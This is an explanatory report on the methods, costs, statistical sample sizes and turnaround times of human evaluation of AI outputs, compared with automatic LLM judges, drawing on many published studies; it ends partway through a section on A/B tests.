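# The cost, delay and poor reproducibility of human evaluation of AI outputs, and why it is kept for model launches and safety assessments

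## How a human evaluation of AI outputs is run

In a human evaluation, people called raters read or open the outputs of an AI system and answer set questions about them, and researchers turn the answers into a score. Researchers have long treated this method as the gold standard for work that has no single right answer, such as a summary or a piece of advice. It costs more and takes longer than scoring by software, and a second study of the same system may produce a different result. By the usual account, developers therefore use software for routine scoring and reserve human raters for new model launches and safety decisions.

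### What gets scored, and by what

The simplest thing raters judge is a single chatbot answer, but they now judge much larger pieces of work too. In *GDPval*, a test of AI models on professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), people from 44 occupations compared spreadsheets, slide decks and other finished work from AI models with a professional's version of the same work.

Evaluation is more complicated for agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A study can judge either the record of what an agent did or the state of things when it stopped. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its last message may be "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

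The same guide sorts graders into code, AI models and people. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge, and the chatbot replies, "About a week. Leave the shells on until you eat them, because peeled eggs dry out." A script could search the reply for the words "7 days". Scripts are fast and cheap and give the same result every time, but this one would mark the correct reply wrong because it says "about a week". For translations and summaries, researchers have long used formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many word sequences a text shares with a reference text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) points out that such metrics only suit tasks where someone can write the target in advance.

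An automatic judge is a language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater. In the basic setup, the researcher gives it the output and any supporting material, such as instructions, scoring criteria or a reference answer, and it returns a score or a preference. Someone first has to calibrate the judge by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on the same outputs and adjusting it where they differ. A study without raters therefore usually depends on an earlier study that had them.

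### Who the raters are

Crowd workers take small jobs through an online marketplace, and the researcher may never speak to them. In a typical case, *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) used three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers per output, all from English-speaking countries, each with more than 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate above 98%.

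Trained raters stay with a project and learn its rules. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, researchers used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

Expert raters judge work in their own field. In *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025) used generalists for most questions about a Fitbit health assistant and specialists for clinical questions and workout plans. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes experts as indispensable for spotting harmful outputs or checking medical advice, and crowd workers as often the only feasible source of large numbers of preferences.

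In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences that used human evaluation on longer texts. Of the papers that gave any background on their raters, half used experts in the subject, 31% used students, and 13% used their own authors.

### The main formats

Suppose a second chatbot answers the question about eggs with "One week, if you refrigerate them within two hours of cooking." A rater could judge the first reply in any of these ways.

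| Format | Question for the rater | Verdict on the first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Is the storage time correct? | Pass |
| Numeric scale | How helpful is the reply, from 1 to 5? | 4 |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of the two replies is better? | The second one |
| Rubric (a written list of criteria) | Is the time correct? Does the reply mention the two-hour limit? Does it include a practical tip? | 2 points out of 3 |

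The same rater, with the same opinions, has now passed the reply, rated it fairly high, ranked it below a rival and taken a point off. These judgments don't contradict each other, which is a good reason to ask what format produced any given score. No single format dominates in practice. Mei and colleagues found yes/no judgments in 26% of the papers they reviewed, pairwise comparison in 22%, Likert scales (on which raters mark how far they agree with a statement such as "This text is fluent") in 22% and other numeric scales in 21%.

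A numeric scale works only if all raters have roughly the same idea of what a 3 means. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts judging paintings, explains that pairwise comparison avoids this problem because it needs only a relative judgment. But a pairwise comparison still produces a winner when both answers are terrible. Researchers usually summarize pairwise verdicts as a win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins, and readers need to know how ties were counted. Winslow and colleagues preferred yes/no questions where possible, reasoning that raters answer them more consistently than Likert questions.

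Work can satisfy a detailed rubric and still fall below professional standards. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, found this when they tried rubrics for freelance projects such as product design. They switched to asking whether a reasonable client would accept the result as the commissioned work. Raters compared the AI's version with a human freelancer's, chose between "not acceptable", "acceptable" and "better than the human version", and wrote down their reasons. This broader question catches failures that nobody thought to list, but it leaves more to the rater's own idea of a reasonable client.

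### The steps of a study

Researchers need to define the quality they want rated, because "good" is too vague. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) provides a form for recording a study's design, on which researchers state what kind of quality they are measuring. For some qualities, they can describe a perfect output. For example, a perfectly grammatical text has no grammatical errors. For fluency, raters can only say which of two texts is better. Whether specificity is desirable depends on the setting. Researchers also record whether raters judge an output by itself, against the input or against outside facts. A rater who sees only a reply about egg safety can judge its clarity, but needs a food safety source to judge its accuracy.

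**Writing the guidelines.** Even a simple question can be ambiguous. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from earlier research, the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which leaves unclear whether the dog must be a real animal, whether it counts if only partly visible, and whether a wolf counts. Good guidelines settle such cases with definitions and worked examples, and they tell raters what to ignore. In *PADMÉ* (2026), raters compared pairs of agent conversations on one named criterion, and the instructions said that a conversation could fail its task and still be the better one on that criterion. Raters then marked each choice as a guess, a leaning or a certainty.

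Researchers usually find gaps in their guidelines by trying them out. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisors, experts in the field revised a draft of the guidelines, and two raters then labelled a pilot set without seeing each other's labels. The researchers studied the disagreements, refined the guidelines and repeated the pilot until the level of agreement was stable, then began full-scale labelling.

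**Choosing the outputs.** A random sample guards against picking flattering examples, while a stratified one ensures that rare but important cases appear. Winslow and colleagues describe sets of hundreds of examples per task as typical. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, the medians were 170 outputs and three raters. Belz and Thomson want researchers to set the number with a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis for this purpose.

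**Recruiting, training and testing the raters.** Even for a small study, *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) used three engineers with at least three years of relevant experience and no previous part in the project. Each went through a two-hour training session with five practice items and a calibration round before judging 40 pairs on five qualities, 200 judgments in all. Researchers who use crowd workers rely more on tests. They use exam sets of items with known answers to identify people who cannot do the task, and attention checks to identify people who are not reading.

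**Collecting the verdicts.** Raters should not know which system produced each output. They should also see the outputs in shuffled order, because a first impression can influence later judgments. Elangovan and colleagues recommend shuffling both the sequence of tasks and the positions within each pair. Raters may still be able to identify a system when its name is hidden. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

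A subtler problem is that people tend to believe text that is easy to read. Elangovan and colleagues advise splitting a long answer into single facts and having raters check them one at a time. This method suits only factual questions, because checking facts separately doesn't show whether a story is coherent.

**Resolving disagreements.** Several raters usually judge the same output, and they sometimes disagree. Only around 30% of the papers in the review by Mei and colleagues describe how disagreements were resolved. Majority vote was the most common method, ahead of averaging and discussion until consensus. In *ShiJianBench*, experts made the final decision.

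**Analysing the results.** The researchers turn verdicts into a pass rate, an average or a win rate, ideally with a margin of error and a figure for inter-rater agreement (how often independent raters gave the same verdict). The number of comparisons can overstate how much information a study holds. Patwardhan and colleagues took three outputs from each model for each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each output, which gave 1,980 comparisons per model. Each task accounts for nine of those comparisons, and if a task suits a model, all nine will probably favour that model, so the study holds less information than one with 1,980 separate tasks would.

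### Evaluation and training data

Developers also pay raters to produce training data, often using the same screens and pairwise questions as in evaluations. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine answers gives 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

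In an evaluation, by contrast, the verdicts measure a finished version of the system. This difference in purpose can change what raters look for. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the InstructGPT raters prioritized helpfulness while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

Using the same people to produce training data and evaluate the model is risky. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous", because a high score then shows that the model has learned to satisfy those particular raters and their quirks, but not whether their judgments capture what matters. The InstructGPT researchers responded by hiring a second group who had produced no training data, and this group's preferences were much the same. That is decent evidence that the model had not just learned to satisfy its original raters.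 But both groups came from the same vendors, so the result is weaker evidence about the preferences of people those vendors would not have hired.

### Why people are the reference standard, and what follows

Open-ended tasks have no answer key. *Metric Match* (2026) gives two reasons for using human judgment instead: people notice qualities such as coherence, factuality and appropriateness, and their judgments express the kind of quality that developers want a model to have. The second reason seems stronger, because if an assistant exists to help people, whether they find it helpful is close to what "quality" means, and any formula only approximates that. The argument is weaker for factual questions, such as how long eggs keep, because the answer doesn't depend on what a rater believes.

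Automatic judges still depend on human evaluation, because researchers measure how good a judge is by comparing it with people. Elangovan and colleagues argue that human evaluation has to become sounder before anyone can draw firm conclusions about the automatic judges meant to replace it.

Winslow and colleagues, who also call human evaluation the gold standard, describe it as potentially "expensive, slow, and subjective". All three limits come from the procedure. The result depends on who the raters are, how they read the guidelines and which outputs they see, so another team, or the same team a month later, may get a different result. The work is slow because the team has to write guidelines, run a pilot, and recruit and train raters before it gets the first usable judgment. It is expensive because the number of paid judgments is the number of outputs multiplied by the number of raters,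 and each new version of the model needs a new set.

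## What a human evaluation costs

### The cost formula

A team pays some of the costs of a human evaluation once, and the rest again for every verdict:

Cost = set-up + outputs × raters per output × hours per verdict × hourly pay × (1 + overhead)

In a pairwise study, each pair counts as one output. Set-up is all the work before the first usable verdict, from writing guidelines to training raters. Overhead is what the team pays beyond the wages for usable verdicts, as a fraction of those wages. It includes the recruiting platform's fee, pay for the time raters spend on attention checks, and pay for verdicts that researchers discard.

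In their review, Mei and colleagues found medians of 170 outputs and three raters per study. A study of that size needs 510 verdicts if every rater judges every output. If each verdict takes three minutes and raters earn $20 an hour, wages come to $510. If overhead adds 20% and a researcher on $50 an hour spends 30 hours on set-up, the total is $2,112, of which set-up accounts for $1,500. In a small study of short texts, the researchers' time can therefore easily cost more than the raters.

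The balance changes as models take on longer and more expert work. Almost anyone can judge a reply about boiled eggs, and it takes a minute or two. To judge a financial model in a spreadsheet, somebody has to open it, trace the formulas and compare the result with the brief, and that person needs to know finance. Hours per verdict and hourly pay therefore rise together, and the formula multiplies them. If a verdict takes 20 times as long and comes from someone who earns four times as much, it costs 80 times as much. This is roughly the distance between chatbot replies and the professional work in GDPval, where experts needed an hour or more per comparison. (Uplift trials, which test how well people do a risky task with and without a model's help, need a different formula, because participants do the task instead of judging it.)

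Set-up gets more expensive too, since guidelines for judging a legal memo need a lawyer's input. The number of outputs can also grow, because the closer two models are in quality, the more comparisons it takes to tell them apart.

### How many comparisons a study needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model is better than the old one. If the two are equally good, the new model's expected win rate in pairwise comparisons is 50%, but the observed rate will vary by chance. With n independent comparisons, the typical size of that variation, called the standard error, is 0.5/√n. For 100 comparisons it is 5 percentage points, so an observed win rate of 54% is very weak evidence that the new model is better.

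Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if two equal models would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. This puts the threshold at 1.96 standard errors from 50%. They also want the study to have enough power, which is the chance of a significant result when the new model really is better. The usual target is 80%. To reach it, the true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

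The true win rate must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors away from 50%. If d is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, then:

d = 2.8 × 0.5/√n = 1.4/√n, which gives n = (1.4/d)²

For a true win rate of 55%, d is 0.05 and n is 28², or 784. For 52%, n is 70², or 4,900. (The standard error is slightly smaller when the true rate isn't exactly 50%, but this barely changes the answer.)

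The table below shows what these numbers of comparisons would cost if raters took three minutes at $20 an hour to compare short chat answers, and one hour at $80 an hour to compare expert deliverables. The costs include only wages, with one rater per comparison.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Short chat answers | Expert deliverables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | $196 | $15,680 |
| 55% | 784 | $784 | $62,720 |
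| 52% | 4,900 | $4,900 | $392,000 |
| 51% | 19,600 | $19,600 | $1,568,000 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the cost of detecting it. This makes raters hard to use during development, when each change may improve a model only slightly. Detecting a 52% win rate on expert deliverables would take 4,900 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, and the team would have to repeat that work for the next version.

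The same formula gives the smallest gap that a study of a given size can reliably detect. With 170 comparisons, that gap is 1.4/√170, or about 11 points, which means the new model has to win about 61% of the time.

In practice, the numbers in the table are closer to a minimum. If a fifth of comparisons end in a tie and the researchers leave ties out, they need 980 comparisons to get 784 decided ones. Adding raters per pair also helps less than adding pairs, because verdicts on the same pair, like GDPval's nine comparisons per task, are not independent. With m raters per pair and a correlation of ρ between their verdicts, a study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many verdicts as it would if they were independent. For three raters and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 2, so 784 verdicts become 1,568.

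A team that only wants a win rate gets more for its money by having one rater judge each pair of outputs and spending the rest on more pairs. Paying for second and third ratings makes more sense when the verdict on a particular output matters, or when new outputs are hard to get, for example because a realistic legal or medical task may take an expert many hours to write.

### Expert pay

An assumed wage of $80 an hour is well within the range recruiters now offer, and far too low for some professions. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. These rates are for AI training work in general, but they are a fair guide to the cost of evaluation because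 the same platforms place the same specialists with AI labs for both purposes.

Medical specialists can cost more. *Metric Match* cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists who label outputs, and some of their tasks take several hours. At $500 an hour, 784 one-hour comparisons would cost $392,000, the same as 4,900 comparisons at $80 each.

People without a specialism cost less than specialists, but often more than $20 an hour. Mercor, which recruits raters for AI labs, offers $50 to $60 an hour in its job posting *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Applicants need either postgraduate study or a degree and two to three years of experience. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which collects postings from job boards, gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in early December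 2026. At that rate, a three-minute comparison costs $2.50 instead of $1, and the study of 784 comparisons costs $1,960.

Advertised rates are a rough guide at best. They show what a recruiter offers, often as a maximum, and the lab presumably pays more than the rater receives. They also vary widely between platforms. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median for law, medicine and finance ranges from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another, so a budget for an expert study could be wrong by a factor of ten.

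### What two studies cost

Few papers report what their human evaluation cost, but *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) gives a full breakdown. The researchers examined whether chatbots that offer mental-health support do too much of the user's thinking for them, for example by giving solutions when a therapist would help the person reflect. Three clinical experts wrote the scoring manual, and graduate students in clinical psychology used it to score replies from five models.

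| Phase | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert calibration and writing the manual | 40 | $2,500 |
| Onboarding reviewers and reliability workshops | 15 | $1,500 |
| Main annotation | 163 | $6,528 |
| Total | 218 | $10,528 |

Human evaluation was the largest cost of the project, even though the researchers also made about 125,000 calls to language models. Set-up took a quarter of the hours but 38% of the money, because the most senior people did much of it. Some of this spending was wasted, because the team trained seven reviewers and then dropped the one whose scores agreed least with the experts'.

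The main annotation was cheap per judgment. Its 4,924 judgments averaged about two minutes and $1.33 each, and for each one a reviewer scored a reply on ten graded qualities, answered five yes/no questions and highlighted the relevant passages. The researchers kept the total down by having people review only 4,100 of the models' 42,230 replies, most of them only once. Judging every reply once would have cost about $56,000 at the same rate.

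The format of the questions also affects the price. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had people judge the same eight texts, two from each of four models, in four question formats. They estimated the cost of each format by multiplying the average time per participant by €12 an hour and by the number of participants a study would need to tell the models apart.

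| Method | Minutes per participant | Participants needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each text on a scale | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Picking the best and worst of four texts | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Saying whether each text meets a criterion | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

Pairwise comparison came out about 22 times as expensive as rating on a scale. Longer sessions explain only a factor of 2.3. The rest comes from the estimated number of participants, which Popp and colleagues extrapolated from five people per method. That is far too few for such an estimate, so the factor of 22 could easily be wrong.

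The difference in time is more believable because it has an obvious cause. Rating eight texts takes eight judgments per criterion, while comparing every pair takes 28. Three of the five people who did the pairwise version found it tedious or exhausting, and some skimmed, so the extra time may not have produced better verdicts. A study that compares only two models avoids this problem, since it has one pair per task.

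All of these prices leave out set-up and overhead. Popp and colleagues tested participants' English beforehand, supervised every session in reserved offices and interviewed people afterwards, and the calculation does not include the staff time for this. Most of the extra work was for their own research on methods, but any study involves some of it.

### The price of an automatic judge

The cost of an automatic judge follows the same kind of formula, with the price of running a model replacing the rater's time and pay. The savings depend heavily on the judge's task.

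*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models build, edit and repair websites. An agent judged each newly built site by opening it in a browser, clicking through it, writing small test programs and scoring the result against a checklist. For edits and repairs, the judge inspected the code changes and screenshots. The researchers tried three Claude models as the judge and measured how well their scores correlated with human scores on 200 samples, where a correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell together perfectly.

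| Judge | Cost per task | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $4.66 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $2.34 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.02 | 0.76 to 0.81 |

The best automated judge costs $4.66 per task. At $20 an hour, that would pay for 14 minutes of a person's time, which may be enough to try out a simple website. A software engineer on $120 an hour would have to finish in just over two minutes to match the judge's price. If the engineer needs 15 minutes, each task costs $30, or about six times as much as the judge. Evaluating one model on all 1,526 tasks in *WebCompass* would then cost $45,780 with engineers and $7,111 with the judge.

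The gap is already much wider for short answers. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on a set of benchmarks. In January 2025, it cost 30 cents a question to score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If judging a pair of short answers takes about as much computation as answering one of these questions, 784 automatic comparisons would have cost $235 at the earlier price and 31 cents at the later one. Human raters at $1 per comparison would have cost $784 both times.

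Across five benchmarks, Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of human evaluation has not fallen similarly, because people's reading speed and pay have not changed on that scale. As models improve, the human judgments that developers most need also tend to be slow ones that require experts.

If the price of the judge in *WebCompass* followed the 13-fold trend, the engineer would go from costing six times as much as the judge to more than 80 times as much within a year. That rate may be too high. Roodman and Bye note that the price of a given level of performance drops about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. Even at 4.7-fold, the engineer would cost about 30 times as much as the judge after a year.

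A better reason for caution is that these estimates hold performance constant, while developers tend to want the best judge they can get, particularly as outputs get harder to judge. Lei and colleagues chose the most expensive of their three judges because it agreed best with people. *The Price of Progress* also notes that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. The price of judging at a fixed standard is falling very quickly, but a team that always switches to the newest model may see its bills fall slowly, or not at all.

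### Hidden costs of automatic judging

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question four common assumptions about automatic judges, including that they are cost-effective, and raise concerns about their economic, environmental and societal impacts. Developers aren't billed for harm to society, so it can't close the price gap between human and automatic evaluation, but it may be a good reason not to treat automatic verdicts as nearly free. Developers do pay other hidden costs of automatic evaluation.

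The most important of these is validation, because the team has to pay for the human verdicts that it checks the judge against. The judge saves money only after enough use to recover that cost:

Break-even number of verdicts = cost of validation / (human cost per verdict − judge's cost per verdict)

At the engineer's assumed $30 per website, 200 human verdicts for validation cost $6,000. Using the judge instead of a human then saves $25.34 per task, so the team breaks even after 237 tasks, less than a sixth of one run through *WebCompass*. When a judge costs almost nothing to run, the break-even point is the number of human verdicts in the validation set.

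Automatic judging therefore saves little or nothing in a small study that a team runs once, because the savings come from using the same judge repeatedly. If the team expects a win rate of 60%, it needs 196 comparisons, and it might as well have people make them all.

*Metric Match* describes a way to make validation itself cheaper by choosing which outputs people label. Other language models score every output, which costs little. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one where the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them across the whole set. People label only that subset. Compared with labelling a random subset, this needed 32.5% fewer human labels for the same accuracy, and it saved up to $1,041.67 on a set of medical texts.

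Maintenance is harder to price. A validation result applies only to one judge model with one set of instructions on one type of output. If the provider retires the model, or the systems under test start to produce a different kind of work, the result may no longer hold. Repeating the 200 human verdicts every three months would cost $24,000 a year, about half of what it would cost to have engineers judge a single model on all 1,526 tasks.

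A more serious objection is that long agent runs raise the cost of every verdict. A judge that has to operate a website uses far more computation than one that reads two paragraphs, and checking a day's work by an agent could take even more. If a run cost $30, the judge would be no cheaper than the engineer. Switching to a cheaper model only partly solves this. Claude Haiku 4.5 cut the price per task by 78%, but its scores followed human scores much less closely, so a team that relies on it may have to spend some of the savings on people to check its verdicts.

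## Why results take days or weeks

Hiring more raters speeds up a human evaluation, but only up to a point. Judging outputs is just part of the turnaround, the time from deciding to run an evaluation to having a usable result. The rest is preparation and analysis, which extra raters do little to speed up.

### Which steps can overlap

Raters can judge different outputs at the same time. For *F-Actor* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue models, 12 computer science researchers each rated 60 samples in sessions that averaged 56 minutes. One person would have needed more than 11 hours to produce all 720 ratings, but 12 people working at once could finish in about an hour. For *EstLLM* (2026), a project on Estonian-language models, 74 students split 1,776 comparisons and did 24 each.

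Most of the other steps have to happen in order. Researchers have to write guidelines before raters can train on them, and can't finish the guidelines until a pilot shows where raters disagree. The *ShiJianBench* team repeated its pilot until agreement was stable, so it couldn't know in advance how many rounds it would need. After the main labelling, experts had to settle the disagreements. Two new raters also labelled 10% of the data to check that the guidelines worked for people who hadn't helped to develop them.

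Some steps can overlap. A team can recruit raters while it drafts the guidelines, test its analysis code on the pilot data, and continue training raters after judging starts. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), researchers trained physician raters by video call, then held frequent office hours and clarified the instructions as ambiguities came up. Starting judging early produces the first verdicts sooner, but raters may have to redo earlier work if a clarification changes what a score means.

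Software is probably a minor cause of delay. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) asked five researchers to set up a minimal evaluation in each of five annotation tools, including their own. Setup took 11 to 25 minutes on average, depending on the tool, although some researchers could not get a tool working at all. A real study needs more configuration, but that is unlikely to take two weeks.

### A worked example

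Suppose the study of 784 comparisons from the section on cost uses expert deliverables, and each comparison takes an hour. Suppose also that preparation takes 10 working days, and reconciling and analysing the verdicts takes 3. Twenty raters working 4 hours a day would complete 80 comparisons a day.

Turnaround = preparation + (comparisons × hours per comparison) / (raters × hours per day) + analysis

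= 10 + 784/80 + 3 = 22.8 working days

That is about four and a half weeks. The table shows what happens with other numbers of raters.

| Raters | Days of judging | Total working days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.6 | 32.6 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 22.8 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 17.9 |
| 80 | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| 196 | 1.0 | 14.0 |

Doubling the raters from 20 to 40 saves about 5 days, but doubling them again to 80 saves only about 2.5 more. No number of raters brings the total below 13 days.

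The team also has to train every rater it adds. With 196 raters instead of 20, each would do only four comparisons. If training takes two hours at $80 an hour, the 176 extra raters add $28,160 to a wage bill of $62,720, and the team gets its result about nine days sooner. The time saved would be smaller if training 196 people took longer than training 20.

Raters also drop out. A quarter of the 99 students who signed up for *EstLLM* never completed the task. If a quarter of the 20 raters in the example quit at the start, judging takes 13 days instead of 10. The delay can be worse if the team gives each rater a fixed batch, because someone then has to notice the gap and reassign the work. Zouhar and Kocmi describe letting raters draw their next item from a shared pool instead, so that faster raters make up for slower ones. But the team then has less control over who judges what, and a harsh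 rater may happen to see one system more often than another.

### Short answers and standing pools

For short chat answers that take three minutes to compare, the same 20 raters would finish 784 comparisons in half a day. The whole study would still take more than 13 days, because preparation and analysis would take as long as before. To get a result within days, the team also needs raters who already know the task and guidelines that already work. If that cuts preparation and analysis to a day each, the study takes two and a half days.

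*AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool like this at Walmart, where three trained raters judge how well products match search queries. Together they produce about 3,000 labels a day, and batches of more than 10,000 labels take three to five working days. At that pace, judging 10,000 labels takes 3.3 days, which is most of the wait, so hiring more raters could shorten it. Walmart's team instead automated the work with specially trained models, and median turnaround fell from five days to between one and three hours.

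Another team at Walmart used an outside labelling service for a similar task and waited much longer. According to Sachdev, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Query-Product Relevance Labeling using Large Language Models for E-commerce Search*, the service took two to three weeks to label 1,000 query-product pairs. Raters often spent about a week learning the task and two more labelling. The service typically collected three to five judgments per pair, so the job may have involved up to 5,000 judgments, which the three in-house raters would finish in under two days at their usual pace.

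A standing pool of raters helps less with long expert tasks. If preparation and analysis take a day each, an evaluation with 784 one-hour comparisons still takes nearly 12 working days with 20 raters.

### How long studies have taken

In the blog post *High Quality Human Evaluations*, Reiter (2021), who researches computer-generated text, advised people to expect a good human evaluation to take several weeks and a very good one several months. He estimated that participants could easily spend tens of hours in total on a good evaluation and hundreds on a very good one. At 784 hours, the worked example is very good by that measure, and it takes weeks instead of months only because 20 people are free for four hours every day.

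Raters are often much less available than that. For *ImagenWorld* (2026), a test of image generators, 22 raters each judged between 500 and 1,000 images, at 30 to 90 seconds per image. The work came to between 4 and 25 hours per person, but it took two months. To prevent fatigue, the researchers limited each rater to 200 images a week, which is 40 minutes per working day at a minute per image. This limit alone meant that 1,000 images took at least five weeks. Fatigue also slows the building of tests. For *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), researchers spread each expert's work on the test data over 30 to 60 days to reduce errors.

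Recruiting experts can take longer than everything else in the worked example. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a medical language model, it took two months to recruit 160 physicians from 14 specialties to review questions and answers. Training reviewers then adds more time, and some of it has to happen in sequence. Badawi and colleagues had every reviewer score the same 400 items in each of two practice rounds. Average agreement with the experts rose by 4.6 percentage points between the rounds, so the second round was probably worth the extra time.

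These delays add up in a large study, such as the one run for the 2025 machine translation conference, WMT. Research teams had to submit their translations by 3 July, four months before the conference in November (WMT, 2025). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers divided the judging into tasks of about an hour and had each passage judged twice. Even with 158 people using the judging system, the work stretched over two months.

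Meanwhile, the organisers released an automatic ranking in August, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking for every language pair except one, but human raters placed it considerably below the best systems. Anyone who chose a system in August based on the automatic scores would probably have chosen the wrong one.

AI developers have less time to wait than conference organisers. In its guide, Anthropic says human studies have a "slow turnaround" and are hard to run frequently, but it doesn't say how long they take.

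### What the delay does to development

During development, a team saves many checkpoints, or versions of the model, and wants to know which changes helped. If it saves one worth testing every week, it will have four newer ones by the time the 23-day study ends. Starting a new study every week would give the team weekly results, but each would describe a model more than four weeks old. Weekly studies would also require about 40 raters working 20 hours a week and cost $62,720 a week in wages.

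A late result about whether a new training method makes answers clearer may well still apply to later checkpoints trained the same way. Late results are much less useful for deciding whether to release a particular version. If the tested version won only 55% of its comparisons, a month of further changes could easily erase that lead, so the team has to evaluate the new version too or assume that nothing important has changed.

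Delay is an even bigger problem for monitoring a product in use. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the retailer Lowe's that automatically scores about 50,000 chatbot records a day. To check the automatic scores, four people labelled 12,980 records in total. Even at the pace of Walmart's three raters, judging one day's records would take people almost 17 working days, so the backlog would grow every day.

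Companies that build products on other developers' models face a similar problem whenever a better model comes out. Anthropic warns that teams without automated tests will need weeks of testing, while competitors with them can upgrade in days. Anthropic benefits when customers upgrade quickly, but the reasoning is sound, because automated tests already exist when the new model arrives, while a human study has to start from the beginning.

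New models overtake academic evaluations even more often. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Among those published in 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor's release.

The evidence that human judging is to blame for this is weak. Among journal articles published after a successor's release, 81% reached the journal when the successor was already out. The median model was 315 days old at submission or preprint posting in studies with human judging and 261 days old in studies with automated scoring. After adjusting for other differences, Gabashvili found no statistically significant difference in model age at that stage. But the comparison included only 60 studies with human judging, and its margin of error runs from 21% younger to 69% older, so a substantial delay is still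 possible.

Results can also be outdated because researchers often start with an old model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses an index of overall capability to compare the models in academic papers with the best one publicly available when the tests were run. In the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with an index score, the best model led by a median of 3.5 points. Waiting for raters can't explain this gap, because it already existed on the day of the test.

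In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) argue that the choice of model contributes more to the delay between a model's release and published results than slow research does. In medical studies, this delay grew from an average of about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Randomised trials tested older models than other studies did, but this difference disappeared among studies of model families still in development. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore attribute the trials' lag to researchers choosing discontinued models.

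That conclusion seems too strong, because slow research can look like a poor choice of model. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and appeared in 2025 would count as a study of a discontinued model, even if GPT-3.5 was a sensible choice at the start. Also, only 22 of the trials tested a model family still in development, which is too few to rule out a delay.

### How A/B tests compare

In an A/B test, a developer gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what the groups do. Anthropic notes that these tests also take days or weeks, but here the delay comes from needing enough users.

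Suppose 40% of users normally return a week after their first visit, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 41%. With the same standards of significance and power as in the pairwise study, the number of users needed in each group is:

n = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.8/0.01)² ≈ 37,600

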